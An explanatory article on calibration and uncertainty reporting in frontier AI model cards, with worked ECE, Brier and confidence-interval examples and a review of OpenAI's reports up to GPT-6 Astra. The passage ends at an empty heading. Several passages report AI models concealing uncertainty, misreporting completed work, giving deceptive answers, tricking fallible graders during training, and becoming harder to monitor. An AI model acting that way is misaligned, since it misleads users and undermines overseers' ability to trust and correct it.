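# Should disclosures about frontier AI models include calibration and uncertainty reporting?

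## What calibration and uncertainty reporting mean

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually release each one with a document called a model card or system card. In it, they describe the model, give its scores on a range of tests and judge whether it poses particular dangers. Some laws now require such documents.

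A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Uncertainty reporting is the broader practice of publishing a result with an estimate of how far off it could be. A developer can report both, report neither, or report them in a way that makes its figures impossible to compare with a competitor's. This raises the question of whether frontier developers should have to report on calibration and uncertainty, and in what form.

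### Model cards and system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a one- to two-page record called a model card. The card lists the model's intended uses and the uses to avoid, describes the test data, and breaks down the results by characteristics such as age and sex. They had small, single-purpose models in mind, and their two example cards cover a smile detector for photographs and a classifier of toxic comments.

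Model cards covered uncertainty from the start. Mitchell and colleagues recommended confidence intervals "when possible", with an explanation of how they were calculated, and the smile detector's card gives 95% intervals. Developers who could not determine a possible harm were to record that they had considered it and that the answer was still unknown. The metrics discussed in the paper do not include calibration. Mitchell and colleagues thought model cards were unlikely, at least in the near term, to be formalised enough to prevent misleading results, and they also wanted outside audits.

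The system card followed in February 2022, when Meta presented it as a way to document a whole product in which several models work together. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a chapter of a report by the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, tells this history and compares the documents developers had published, which varied widely. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model listed the sources of the training data with percentages, but the card for its successor mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave neither the model's size nor its training method. NTIA wrote that such uneven documentation makes it difficult to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns". Similarly, when an error bar is missing, the reader cannot tell whether the developer never calculated one or calculated it and left it out.

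### Three kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a developer gives its model 100 chemistry questions. The model gets 69 right, and the developer concludes that it would be little help to someone trying to make a chemical weapon. A report on this evaluation could disclose three kinds of uncertainty.

A disclosure can report how well calibrated the model's answers are. If the model gave a confidence level with each answer, the developer can check whether the confident answers were right as often as those levels implied. This matters most to a user who receives a single answer and has to decide whether to check it.

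Evaluation uncertainty is uncertainty about the 69% figure itself. The figure might have been 60% or 75% with other questions, another run of the same questions, or differently worded instructions. This uncertainty exists even if the model never expresses any confidence, and it matters to anyone comparing two models or checking whether a score crosses a threshold.

The developer's uncertainty about its risk verdict is harder to quantify. The verdict depends on whether the questions resemble the work of making a weapon, whether the testers elicited the model's full capabilities, and what a determined person could do with its help. No formula turns 69 out of 100 into a probability that the verdict is wrong. The developer can still give a probability or a range, or name the findings that would change its verdict.

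These uncertainties vary independently. A developer can test a badly overconfident model on 10,000 questions and measure its overconfidence to within a percentage point, or test a perfectly calibrated model on 20 questions and learn almost nothing about its accuracy. Neither result would do much to settle the developer's verdict on risk. Outsiders can also check a model's calibration more easily than a developer's risk verdicts, because the model answers thousands of questions with known answers. A developer issues only a handful of verdicts a year, and no one may ever learn whether most of them were right.

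### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the definition that most later work uses. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p between 0 and 1,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

No finite test can establish calibration exactly, because confidence can take any value and few answers will share the same one. Testers therefore group answers with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.

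Take the 100 answers again, and suppose that the model used only three confidence levels.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 8.5 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 | 0 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5.0 |
| All | 100 | 69 | 69% | | 0.07 | 19.8 |

On the diagram, the 70% group sits on the diagonal and the other two lie below it, which means overconfidence. The diagram gives no sign of how many answers stand behind each point, as Guo and colleagues note, so a dramatic gap may rest on a few answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) takes the numbers into account. It is the average gap, weighted by the share of answers in each bin:

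ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

In this example, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.07. The difference between average confidence (76%) and overall accuracy (69%) is also seven points, but the two measures match only because no group is underconfident. If the model had got 12 of its 20 least confident answers right instead of 8, its overall accuracy would have been 73%, three points below its average confidence, but its ECE would still have been 0.07.

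The Brier score works answer by answer and needs no bins. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for weather forecasts. In the form now usual for yes-or-no outcomes, with p for the stated probability and o for the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), it is

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − o)²

A right answer at 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The 50 answers at 90% add 40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 = 8.5. All 100 answers add 19.8, and dividing by 100 gives a score of 0.198, where lower is better. Brier's original score summed over both outcomes, "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and would be 0.396 here. Anyone comparing published Brier scores has to check which version each one uses.

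Claiming false certainty worsens a model's score under this rule. If the model had claimed 100% on its 50 most confident answers, they would have added 10 to the sum instead of 8.5. If it had claimed 80%, its true success rate, they would have added 8. A developer could game ECE, however. A model that attached 69% to every answer would have an ECE of zero, although its confidence would be useless for telling good answers from bad. Its Brier score would be 0.214, worse than that of the overconfident model.

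The example also shows that miscalibration may account for little of a Brier score. If the developer corrected the model's confidence in every group, replacing 90% with 80% and 50% with 40%, the score would fall only from 0.198 to 0.191. The rest reflects how hard the questions were for the model and how poorly its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure that separation with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The three-level example has an AUROC of 0.67, with ties counting half.

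ECE also tends to overstate miscalibration on small tests, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy add up even when they run in opposite directions. A perfectly calibrated model that gave 50, 30 and 20 answers at the same three confidence levels would have an ECE of about 0.05 on average. The 0.07 in the example is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, and a report that gave it without the number of questions would mislead readers.

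Calibration also has to be measured for each model, because a reader can't infer it from how capable or how new the model is. Guo and colleagues found that a deep image classifier was more accurate than a much smaller one of an older design, but also far more overconfident. Four years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some of the newest families of image classifiers were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

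### The error on a test score

What would the model have scored on 100 other questions of the same sort? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, approaches a test as an experiment. The questions are a random draw from a much larger pool, and the score is an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, gives the usual formula for the standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth. With p for the score and n for the number of questions:

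Standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.69 × 0.31/100) = 0.046

95% confidence interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error = 0.69 ± 0.09

The interval runs from about 60% to 78%. If testers repeatedly drew new sets of 100 questions and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the score for the whole pool. Other formulas work better for small samples and extreme scores. One of them, the Wilson method in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a similar interval here, 59% to 77%.

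The developer would need about 900 questions to reduce the margin from nine points to three, and about 8,200 to reduce it to one. Differences between models are even less certain than single scores. If a rival model scored 75 on a separate set of 100 questions, its six-point lead would have an interval from −6 to +18. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the differences question by question, which removes part of the noise. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, the interval shrinks to roughly −3 to +15, so the lead could still be due to chance.

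An interval for the choice of questions assumes that they were drawn at random from a larger pool. Test makers rarely have such a pool; they gather exam papers or commission questions from experts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a NIST publication, offers a statistical framework for such cases. According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, the framework separates benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across a broader population of similar questions). If a developer reports "69%" without saying which it means, readers can't tell whether the figure needs an interval for the choice of questions. Even a narrow interval describes the wrong population if the test questions are unlike those that users ask.

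Related questions also make a score less certain. In some reading tests, many questions concern the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. When Miller accounted for this grouping in one such test, DROP, the standard error was three times as large. If the range "60% to 78%" became three times as wide, it would run from roughly 42% to 96%.

Grading errors distort calibration as well as accuracy, because a right answer that the model gave at 95% confidence and the grader marked wrong looks like overconfidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 100 trivia questions to two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, and had a program compare the answers with a list of accepted ones. Measured accuracy was 86% and 88%. They then reread every answer that the program had marked wrong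 and found several correct ones, such as "Hazell" where the list had "James Hazell". The list also wrongly credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles instead of eight. After they corrected these errors and dropped one disputed question, accuracy was 90.9% and 91.9%. They did not reread the answers marked right, so they would have missed any wrong ones among them. A second AI model did worse as a grader in their exercise on biographical claims, where they overturned 15 of its 20 judgments that a claim contradicted Wikipedia.

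Finally, a formula that takes only p and n misses variation caused by a test's settings, such as the wording of prompts and the method of scoring. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, distinguishes this variation from the effects of question choice and chance differences between runs, but its own intervals cover only question choice. It also cites earlier work in which, on 15 of 25 test tasks, at least one pair of paraphrased prompts produced model rankings that ran in opposite directions. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered the prompts of six multiple-choice tests and found that small changes to words consistently lowered scores, while paraphrases did comparatively little harm for most models.

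Some testers go further and account for several sources of uncertainty. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning test of 37 questions, placed OpenAI's GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, based on a sample of five people. The interval ran from the 86th percentile to the 100th once the calculation allowed for the choice of questions, the choice of people and differences between runs. The choice of people contributed about as much uncertainty as the choice of questions. A report that compares a model with "experts" could easily overlook this source of error.

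### Where a model's confidence comes from

Measuring calibration requires a confidence level for each answer. Testers can read it from the language model's internal probabilities, ask the model for a percentage, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, testers can take the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescale them to add up to one. For a longer answer, they have to combine the probabilities of several tokens, for instance by taking the geometric mean so that long answers don't score low just because they are long. Outsiders often cannot do this with commercial models because the developers do not release the probabilities.

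*CALIBER* (2026) points out that even with access, these numbers measure how likely the next tokens are, not whether the answer is correct. A model may split its probability between "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens", giving each a low figure although both are right. Written-out reasoning raises the figure instead. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) ran models that handle images and text through repeated rounds of reasoning and answering on 200 mathematical questions. After one round, with the earlier reasoning and answer still in view, the models gave their answers a probability close to 1. By then the probability mostly reflects how well the answer fits the text just before it, so a wrong answer that follows from flawed reasoning can also get a high probability.

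Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much that preceding text matters. They took five open models and four question sets, held every answer and therefore its correctness fixed, and read the answer's token probability in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt under which the model had originally produced the answer. Judged by average probability, the models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set after the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 after the original prompt.

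Asking the model for a percentage works with any chatbot, but the percentage is itself generated text. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, shapes how the model expresses certainty. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 open models on eight classification tasks. The average correlation was 0.135, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The assistants' stated confidence was also less accurate than that of the corresponding models before post-training, with an average ECE of 0.287 against 0.191. Zhang and colleagues do not treat the token probabilities as the truth, so the weak correlation does not show whether the stated confidence or the token probability is wrong on a given question.

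Agreement across repeated samples needs neither internal access nor any self-assessment by the model. Testers put the question K times, with some randomness in the model's output, and calculate

Agreement = (samples that give the most common answer) ÷ K

The figure is coarse when K is small, and each extra sample costs money, especially with models that reason at length. The figure also measures only how stable an answer is, and a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it reliably. Meyer and colleagues asked each trivia question three more times. All three extra samples matched the original answer for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

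Their study also shows how the choice of method affects the measured calibration of the same set of answers. Besides asking the model for a confidence percentage with its answer and checking the answer's agreement with three further samples, they asked the model to rate its finished answer in a separate request.

| Source of the confidence | ECE, DeepSeek Flash | ECE, Claude Sonnet 5 | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 |
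|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage given with the answer | 0.029 | 0.048 | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Rating of the finished answer | 0.133 | 0.075 | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more samples | 0.064 | 0.144 | 0.765 | 0.790 |

A developer free to choose could truthfully report an expected calibration error (ECE) of either 0.03 or 0.13 for DeepSeek Flash. Rewording the request for a confidence rating was alone enough to move between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% confidence threshold.

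With only eight or nine errors per model, the ranking of the methods is uncertain. Del and colleagues tested far more questions, about 13,600, on three open reasoning models. They also found that with few samples, agreement separated right from wrong answers less well than stated confidence did. Averaging the two signals helped considerably. In mathematics, the average reached an AUROC of 0.84 with two samples, compared with 0.71 for a single stated percentage. Meyer and colleagues found no reliable gain from averaging, but their intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate one, so the larger study deserves more weight on this point.

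An ECE reported without its method is therefore close to meaningless. Kim and Kang list what a reader would need, including the full prompt, the rule for marking answers correct, how the bins were set up, and a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside the ECE.

### Abstention and coverage

Confidence is most useful when a decision depends on it. A model can use its confidence to decide whether to answer a question or abstain, for example by saying that it does not know. Coverage is the share of questions that it attempts. If the model in the example abstained whenever its confidence was 50%, its coverage would fall to 80%. It would get 61 of those 80 answers right, so its accuracy on attempted questions would rise from 69% to 76%, and its wrong answers would drop from 31 to 19. If it answered only at 90% confidence, its coverage would be 50% and its accuracy 80%. Anyone reporting the accuracy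 of a model that may abstain therefore needs to report its coverage too.

Publishers also use "hallucination rate" for several different shares of false answers. If a model answers 61 of 100 questions correctly, gets 19 wrong and abstains on 20, its hallucination rate could be 19% of all questions, 24% of the questions it attempted, or 49% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

Whether a model abstains depends partly on how testers score it. Eight of the 20 least certain answers in the example are right, so under plain right-or-wrong marking the model would lose eight marks by abstaining on all 20. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that abstaining is never the best choice under such marking. It also surveys the tests behind popular leaderboards and finds only one, WildBench, that gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. If testers deducted one mark for each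 wrong answer, the same 20 answers would gain 8 marks and lose 12, and the model would score higher by saying that it did not know.

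## OpenAI's reports from GPT-4 to GPT-6

The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which OpenAI published with the model in March 2023, includes two reliability diagrams, one for the model before post-training and one for the model after. Both use the probabilities that the model gave to the options A, B, C and D on a subset of MMLU, a public multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Before post-training, the points lie almost on the diagonal and the ECE is 0.007. After post-training, the ECE is 0.074. OpenAI wrote in the caption that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

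The diagrams pool all four options, including the three the model did not choose, which makes the miscalibration look smaller than a user would find it. Suppose a model gives its first choice 97% and the other options 1% each, while the first choice is right 85% of the time and each of the others 5%. The gap is 12 points for the first choice and 4 for each of the others, so the average over all four is 6 points, half the gap on the answer the user sees. If GPT-4's errors followed this pattern, an ECE of 0.074 would mean that its chosen answers were overconfident by about 15 points. The caption doesn't give the number of questions in the subset, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for either figure.

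Researchers at Anthropic had seen a similar pattern eight months earlier. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models with up to 52 billion parameters, small by today's standards. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the larger text predictors were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size. It got worse when the researchers replaced one of the options with "none of the above". A model post-trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated too, but they could largely repair it with a single adjustment, called temperature, which flattens the probabilities:

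new p = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all options)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* corrected its post-trained model's confidence with a temperature of T = 2.5. At that temperature, a model that had given four options 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% would give them about 68%, 11%, 11% and 11%. The order of the options stays the same. Post-training had therefore distorted the scale of the model's confidence more than it had destroyed the information in it. The GPT-4 report doesn't show the post-trained model's calibration after such a correction, so readers can't tell how much of the lost calibration OpenAI could have recovered.

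Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. The predictions were useful on the kinds of questions used in training but poorly calibrated on new kinds. A developer that reports calibration on one test should therefore not expect readers to assume it holds on others.

### Whether post-training still harms calibration

The diagrams are more than three years old, and post-training has changed a lot since. Much of it now consists of reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains how this can produce overconfidence. A model may learn to sound sure, or to trick a fallible grader, even when its own reasoning indicates doubt, because doing so successfully earns a high reward.

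The form of the reward matters here. If a grader pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model gains nothing by stating its confidence honestly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty:

Reward = o − (q − o)², where o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence q equals p. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and accurately stating that probability. In the experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while the modified reward improved it without reducing accuracy.

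Reasoning may also improve calibration. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six models that reason at length with counterparts that do not, on six datasets. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. This does not contradict Damani and colleagues, who followed a model through training with a given reward rather than comparing finished models.

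In the largest comparison from 2026, Zhang and colleagues found instead that post-training made stated confidence less accurate on average. They tested open models on classification tasks, so the result may not apply to OpenAI's models. Kim and Kang's work on context is also a reason for caution about any before-and-after comparison that changes the prompt as well as the model.

Whether post-training damages calibration depends on choices that developers rarely publish, so nobody can infer the calibration of GPT-5 or GPT-6 from the GPT-4 diagrams.

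### SimpleQA

OpenAI's researchers returned to the subject in October 2024 with SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Short-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*). They chose questions that were hard for GPT-4 and had a grader mark each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

OpenAI's 2024 paper "Measuring short-form factuality in large language models" tested the calibration of four OpenAI models in two ways. It asked them to state their confidence as a percentage, and it asked each question 100 times to see how often a model repeated the same answer. All four models overstated their confidence when asked for a percentage. The larger models were better calibrated than the smaller ones. The early reasoning model o1-preview was the best calibrated, and how often it gave an answer roughly matched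 how often that answer was correct.

OpenAI's later model reports still used the SimpleQA questions but left out the calibration measures. In August 2025, the GPT-5 system card gave each model's accuracy and "hallucination rate" on those questions with web access switched off. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave the same two figures that October for two versions of ChatGPT's default model. The last two columns below are calculated from the published ones, assuming the hallucination rate is a share of all questions.

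| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Not attempted | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |
| o3 (its predecessor) | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini (its predecessor) | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 26% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-4o (its predecessor) | 44% | 52% | 4% | 46% |
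| Default model, 15 August 2025 | 46% | 49% | 5% | 48% |
| Default model, 3 October 2025 | 44% | 52% | 4% | 46% |

OpenAI does not state the denominator in either document. If the rate were a share of attempted questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini would have declined about 70% of the questions instead of 52%. When OpenAI announced its 2025 paper on why models guess, it reported that this model declined 52%, which confirms that the denominator is all questions.

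The two small reasoning models show why accuracy is not enough. Although o4-mini is slightly more accurate than its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, it answers three in four questions incorrectly, while the newer model declines to answer about half. This helps users, but the newer model is still wrong on more than half of the questions it attempts. The card gives no confidence figure for each answer, so readers can't tell whether the model flagged those wrong answers as doubtful or presented them as facts.

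The October addendum accompanied an update that improved the default model's responses to people in mental distress. On SimpleQA, accuracy fell by two points and the rate of wrong answers rose by three. OpenAI did not comment on the decline or report error bars. With about 4,000 questions, the difference between two independent scores has a margin of error of roughly 2.2 points, so the fall in accuracy could be due to chance, but the rise in wrong answers probably isn't.

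### Errors in realistic conversations

SimpleQA questions have short answers, such as a name or a date, while most ChatGPT replies run to several paragraphs. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI also tested the models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on. It used a grading model with web access to check the replies for factual errors, then calculated the share of factual claims that contained a minor or major error and the share of replies that contained at least one major error.

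| Comparison | Change in claims with an error | Change in replies with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main against GPT-4o | −26% | −44% |
| gpt-5-thinking against o3 | −65% | −78% |

OpenAI calls the first of these measures the hallucination rate as well, so the term has two meanings within one section of the card.

People who checked the claims independently agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff looked into the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people had, which OpenAI took as support for the grader. This is a reasonable argument for using the grader to compare two models, since it judges both, but its disagreement with people on a quarter of claims leaves the absolute error rate uncertain. In a second set of tests, OpenAI used o3 to list the claims in long answers and check them online, and reported that gpt-5-thinking made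 over five times fewer errors than o3. This means o3 was grading its own answers as well as those of gpt-5-thinking. If o3 tends to mark its own mistakes as correct, the true difference is larger than the reported one.

These tests measure something that matters to users and that multiple-choice questions do not capture. However, the tests do not measure the model's confidence, so a reply that presents a false claim as certain can receive the same mark as one that calls the claim doubtful.

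Elsewhere in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI tested whether models recognise when they cannot answer. On AbstentionBench, a set of underspecified, ill-posed or unanswerable questions, gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, up from 44% for o3. In another test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts. It classed 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% of gpt-5-thinking's. gpt-5-thinking did much better on the second test, which suggests that models learn to notice an obviously missing input more easily than a faulty question.

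### Concealed uncertainty in GPT-5.6

The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) no longer includes SimpleQA. Its only test uses ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged error significantly less often.

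OpenAI also reports on "concealed uncertainty" in the card's alignment section, which covers whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. To forecast the new model's behaviour, OpenAI had it rewrite the last reply in past conversations, and an automated judge labelled the results. OpenAI predicted 10% less concealed uncertainty than with GPT-5.5 and about 30% less misrepresentation of completed work.

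The 10% reduction is the less certain of these two changes. OpenAI tested each category at a significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed. It checked its method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the simulated rates with those in the model's real traffic. They were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and some of the gaps were too large to be noise. Comparing one simulation with another cancels part of this error, since both models go through the same procedure, but how much is unknown.

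Even a precise figure for concealed uncertainty would not measure calibration. OpenAI's judges identify misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it replies. Going by its name, concealed uncertainty is a mismatch between the doubt in that reasoning and the reply the user receives. The test would therefore miss confident errors, where the reasoning contains no doubt to conceal, and these are the errors that reliability diagrams are best at exposing. It does catch doubts that the model leaves out of its reply, which the diagrams can't.

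In August, OpenAI updated the versions of GPT-5.6 used in ChatGPT. The accompanying card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), has a fuller hallucination section that covers three sets of prompts: conversations heavy in factual claims, conversations with user-flagged errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. For each set, OpenAI measured the share of claims with an error and the share of replies with at least one. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% lower on the other two sets. OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting in use, because most ChatGPT use is at that setting. A doctor or lawyer could learn from the error rates that the new model makes fewer mistakes in their field, but not whether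 its more confident statements are more reliable.

### The GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026, alongside the most capable model it had broadly released until then. The card is far longer than the GPT-4 report's safety material and covers subjects that hardly existed in 2023, such as whether the model can evade the systems that monitor it. Its section on hallucination consists of one short passage and a chart.

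The test again uses de-identified conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI reports the share of replies with any factual error, which it calls the "response-level hallucination rate", and the share that repeat the specific error the user had flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The improvement was greatest at very low reasoning settings, where the model has little time to check its answers.

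OpenAI rightly warns against reading the figures as the rate at which ChatGPT makes mistakes. The conversations are especially likely to provoke errors, so OpenAI expects the rates to be much higher than in ordinary use. The card therefore gives users no estimate of how often Astra is wrong in ordinary use.

The choice of conversations also affects the comparison between models. Users flagged them because an earlier model had failed, so the set is biased against the models that failed. A successor can look better partly because it tends to fail on different questions. OpenAI does not name the earlier models, but if GPT-5.6 Sol was among them, part of Astra's lead comes from the selection. Users also flag only the errors they notice, so the set will contain few of the plausible, confident mistakes that calibration is meant to guard against.

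Neither measure accounts for how often a model answers, so a model could improve on both by declining more often. Astra may well have improved by knowing more, but to show that, OpenAI would need to report how many replies gave a substantive answer.

The text of the card does not report calibration. It gives no ECE or Brier score for the model's answers and does not compare stated confidence with accuracy. The appendices that OpenAI added later in September for the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and for dots, its always-on agents, do not report calibration either. This finding covers only the card and its appendices.

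Two results come close to calibration or uncertainty reporting. In a simulation of coding work within OpenAI, Astra received low-severity flags on 13.62% of tasks, compared with 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and concealed uncertainty was among the categories that declined. The second result comes from a biology test in which the model predicts the mutations that will appear as a virus and its bacterial host evolve together. The model scores every candidate mutation, and OpenAI calculates the negative log-likelihood of the mutations that occurred. Like the Brier score, this measure penalises false certainty, and lower scores are better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.35, Astra scored 13.13, and a version of Astra without its usual refusals scored 12.58. OpenAI uses the test to look for dangerous capabilities, and the score reflects both biological knowledge and calibration, so it cannot serve as a calibration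 report.

Outsiders can also no longer check the results. MMLU is public, so anyone with access to the model's probabilities could have repeated the GPT-4 test, and anyone can run SimpleQA. OpenAI has good reason to keep its users' flagged conversations private, but this means that only OpenAI can produce the factuality figures in its latest cards.

### Possible reasons for the change

OpenAI has not explained in these cards why it stopped publishing a calibration measure. It has documented a shift towards open-ended use, and wrote in the GPT-5 card that it had focused on reducing hallucinations in complex, open-ended answers and had added tests for that purpose. Reliability diagrams suit such answers badly, because a five-paragraph reply may contain thirty claims and has no single probability of being right. This explains the new tests but doesn't explain why OpenAI dropped calibration.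 OpenAI's graders already divide long answers into claims and mark each one as true or false. To measure calibration, OpenAI would also need the model's confidence in each claim, and a grader accurate enough that its errors would not look like overconfidence in the model.

The use of reasoning models may explain why OpenAI did not repeat the 2023 diagrams for Astra, though this is an inference and OpenAI has not given it as its reason. Written-out reasoning pushes token probabilities towards 1, so the same diagrams could be misleading. This is a good reason to stop using token probabilities as the measure, but it does not explain why OpenAI has not replaced them. Wei and colleagues had already measured a reasoning model's calibration using stated percentages and repeated answers.

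OpenAI has cited saturation, the point at which models score so high that a test no longer separates them, when replacing tests of disallowed content. In the Astra card, it also gave saturation as the reason for dropping two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. OpenAI does not apply this reasoning to calibration or SimpleQA in the cards, and the published results would not support it. The best GPT-5 model answered only 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly without web access, and GPT-4 was far from perfectly calibrated after post-training.

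Commercial interest is the most speculative explanation. The second GPT-4 diagram was unflattering, a single ECE would invite a ranking against competitors, and relative improvements such as "78% fewer" errors are easier to advertise. But OpenAI publishes plenty of other unflattering results. The October addendum showed a decline on SimpleQA. OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-5.6 card that the new model went beyond users' intentions more often than its predecessor, and in the Astra card that the model had become harder to monitor. A company trying to hide bad news would have had more reason to withhold these results than calibration figures.

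OpenAI may also have come to see expressing uncertainty as a matter of honesty. Its recent cards treat hiding uncertainty as misalignment, alongside falsely reporting that work is finished. This too is an inference from where the measure appears in the cards, but it fits the documents better than a commercial motive does. It would also explain how OpenAI could report more on whether models disclose uncertainty while dropping calibration from its cards. Measuring both would take little work. OpenAI could ask for a percentage confidence with each SimpleQA answer, as its researchers did in 2024, and publish the resulting calibration diagram beside the error rates.

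## An independent test and its use in Anthropic's and Google's reports

Only OpenAI can run the factuality tests in its latest cards, but Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, gives one set of factual questions to models from all the leading developers. Its test, AA-Omniscience, counts abstentions separately from wrong answers. Anthropic has published a similar kind of score in a system card. These scores show how willing a model is to guess, which readers can easily confuse with how well calibrated it is.

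### Questions and grades

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test as a measure of factual recall and "knowledge calibration". The test's 6,000 questions, derived from academic and industry sources, cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences and mathematics. Models have to answer from memory, as in SimpleQA without web access.

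Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. As Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains, the company filtered out questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had already published, added new ones and repaired some that were ambiguous or contained errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna compares each response with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Two scores follow from these grades:

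Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A model scores 0 if it abstains on every question or gets as many right as wrong. The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so if a model with a rate of 59% got 70% of all questions right, about 18% of its responses would be false, not 59%.

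### Results in late 2026

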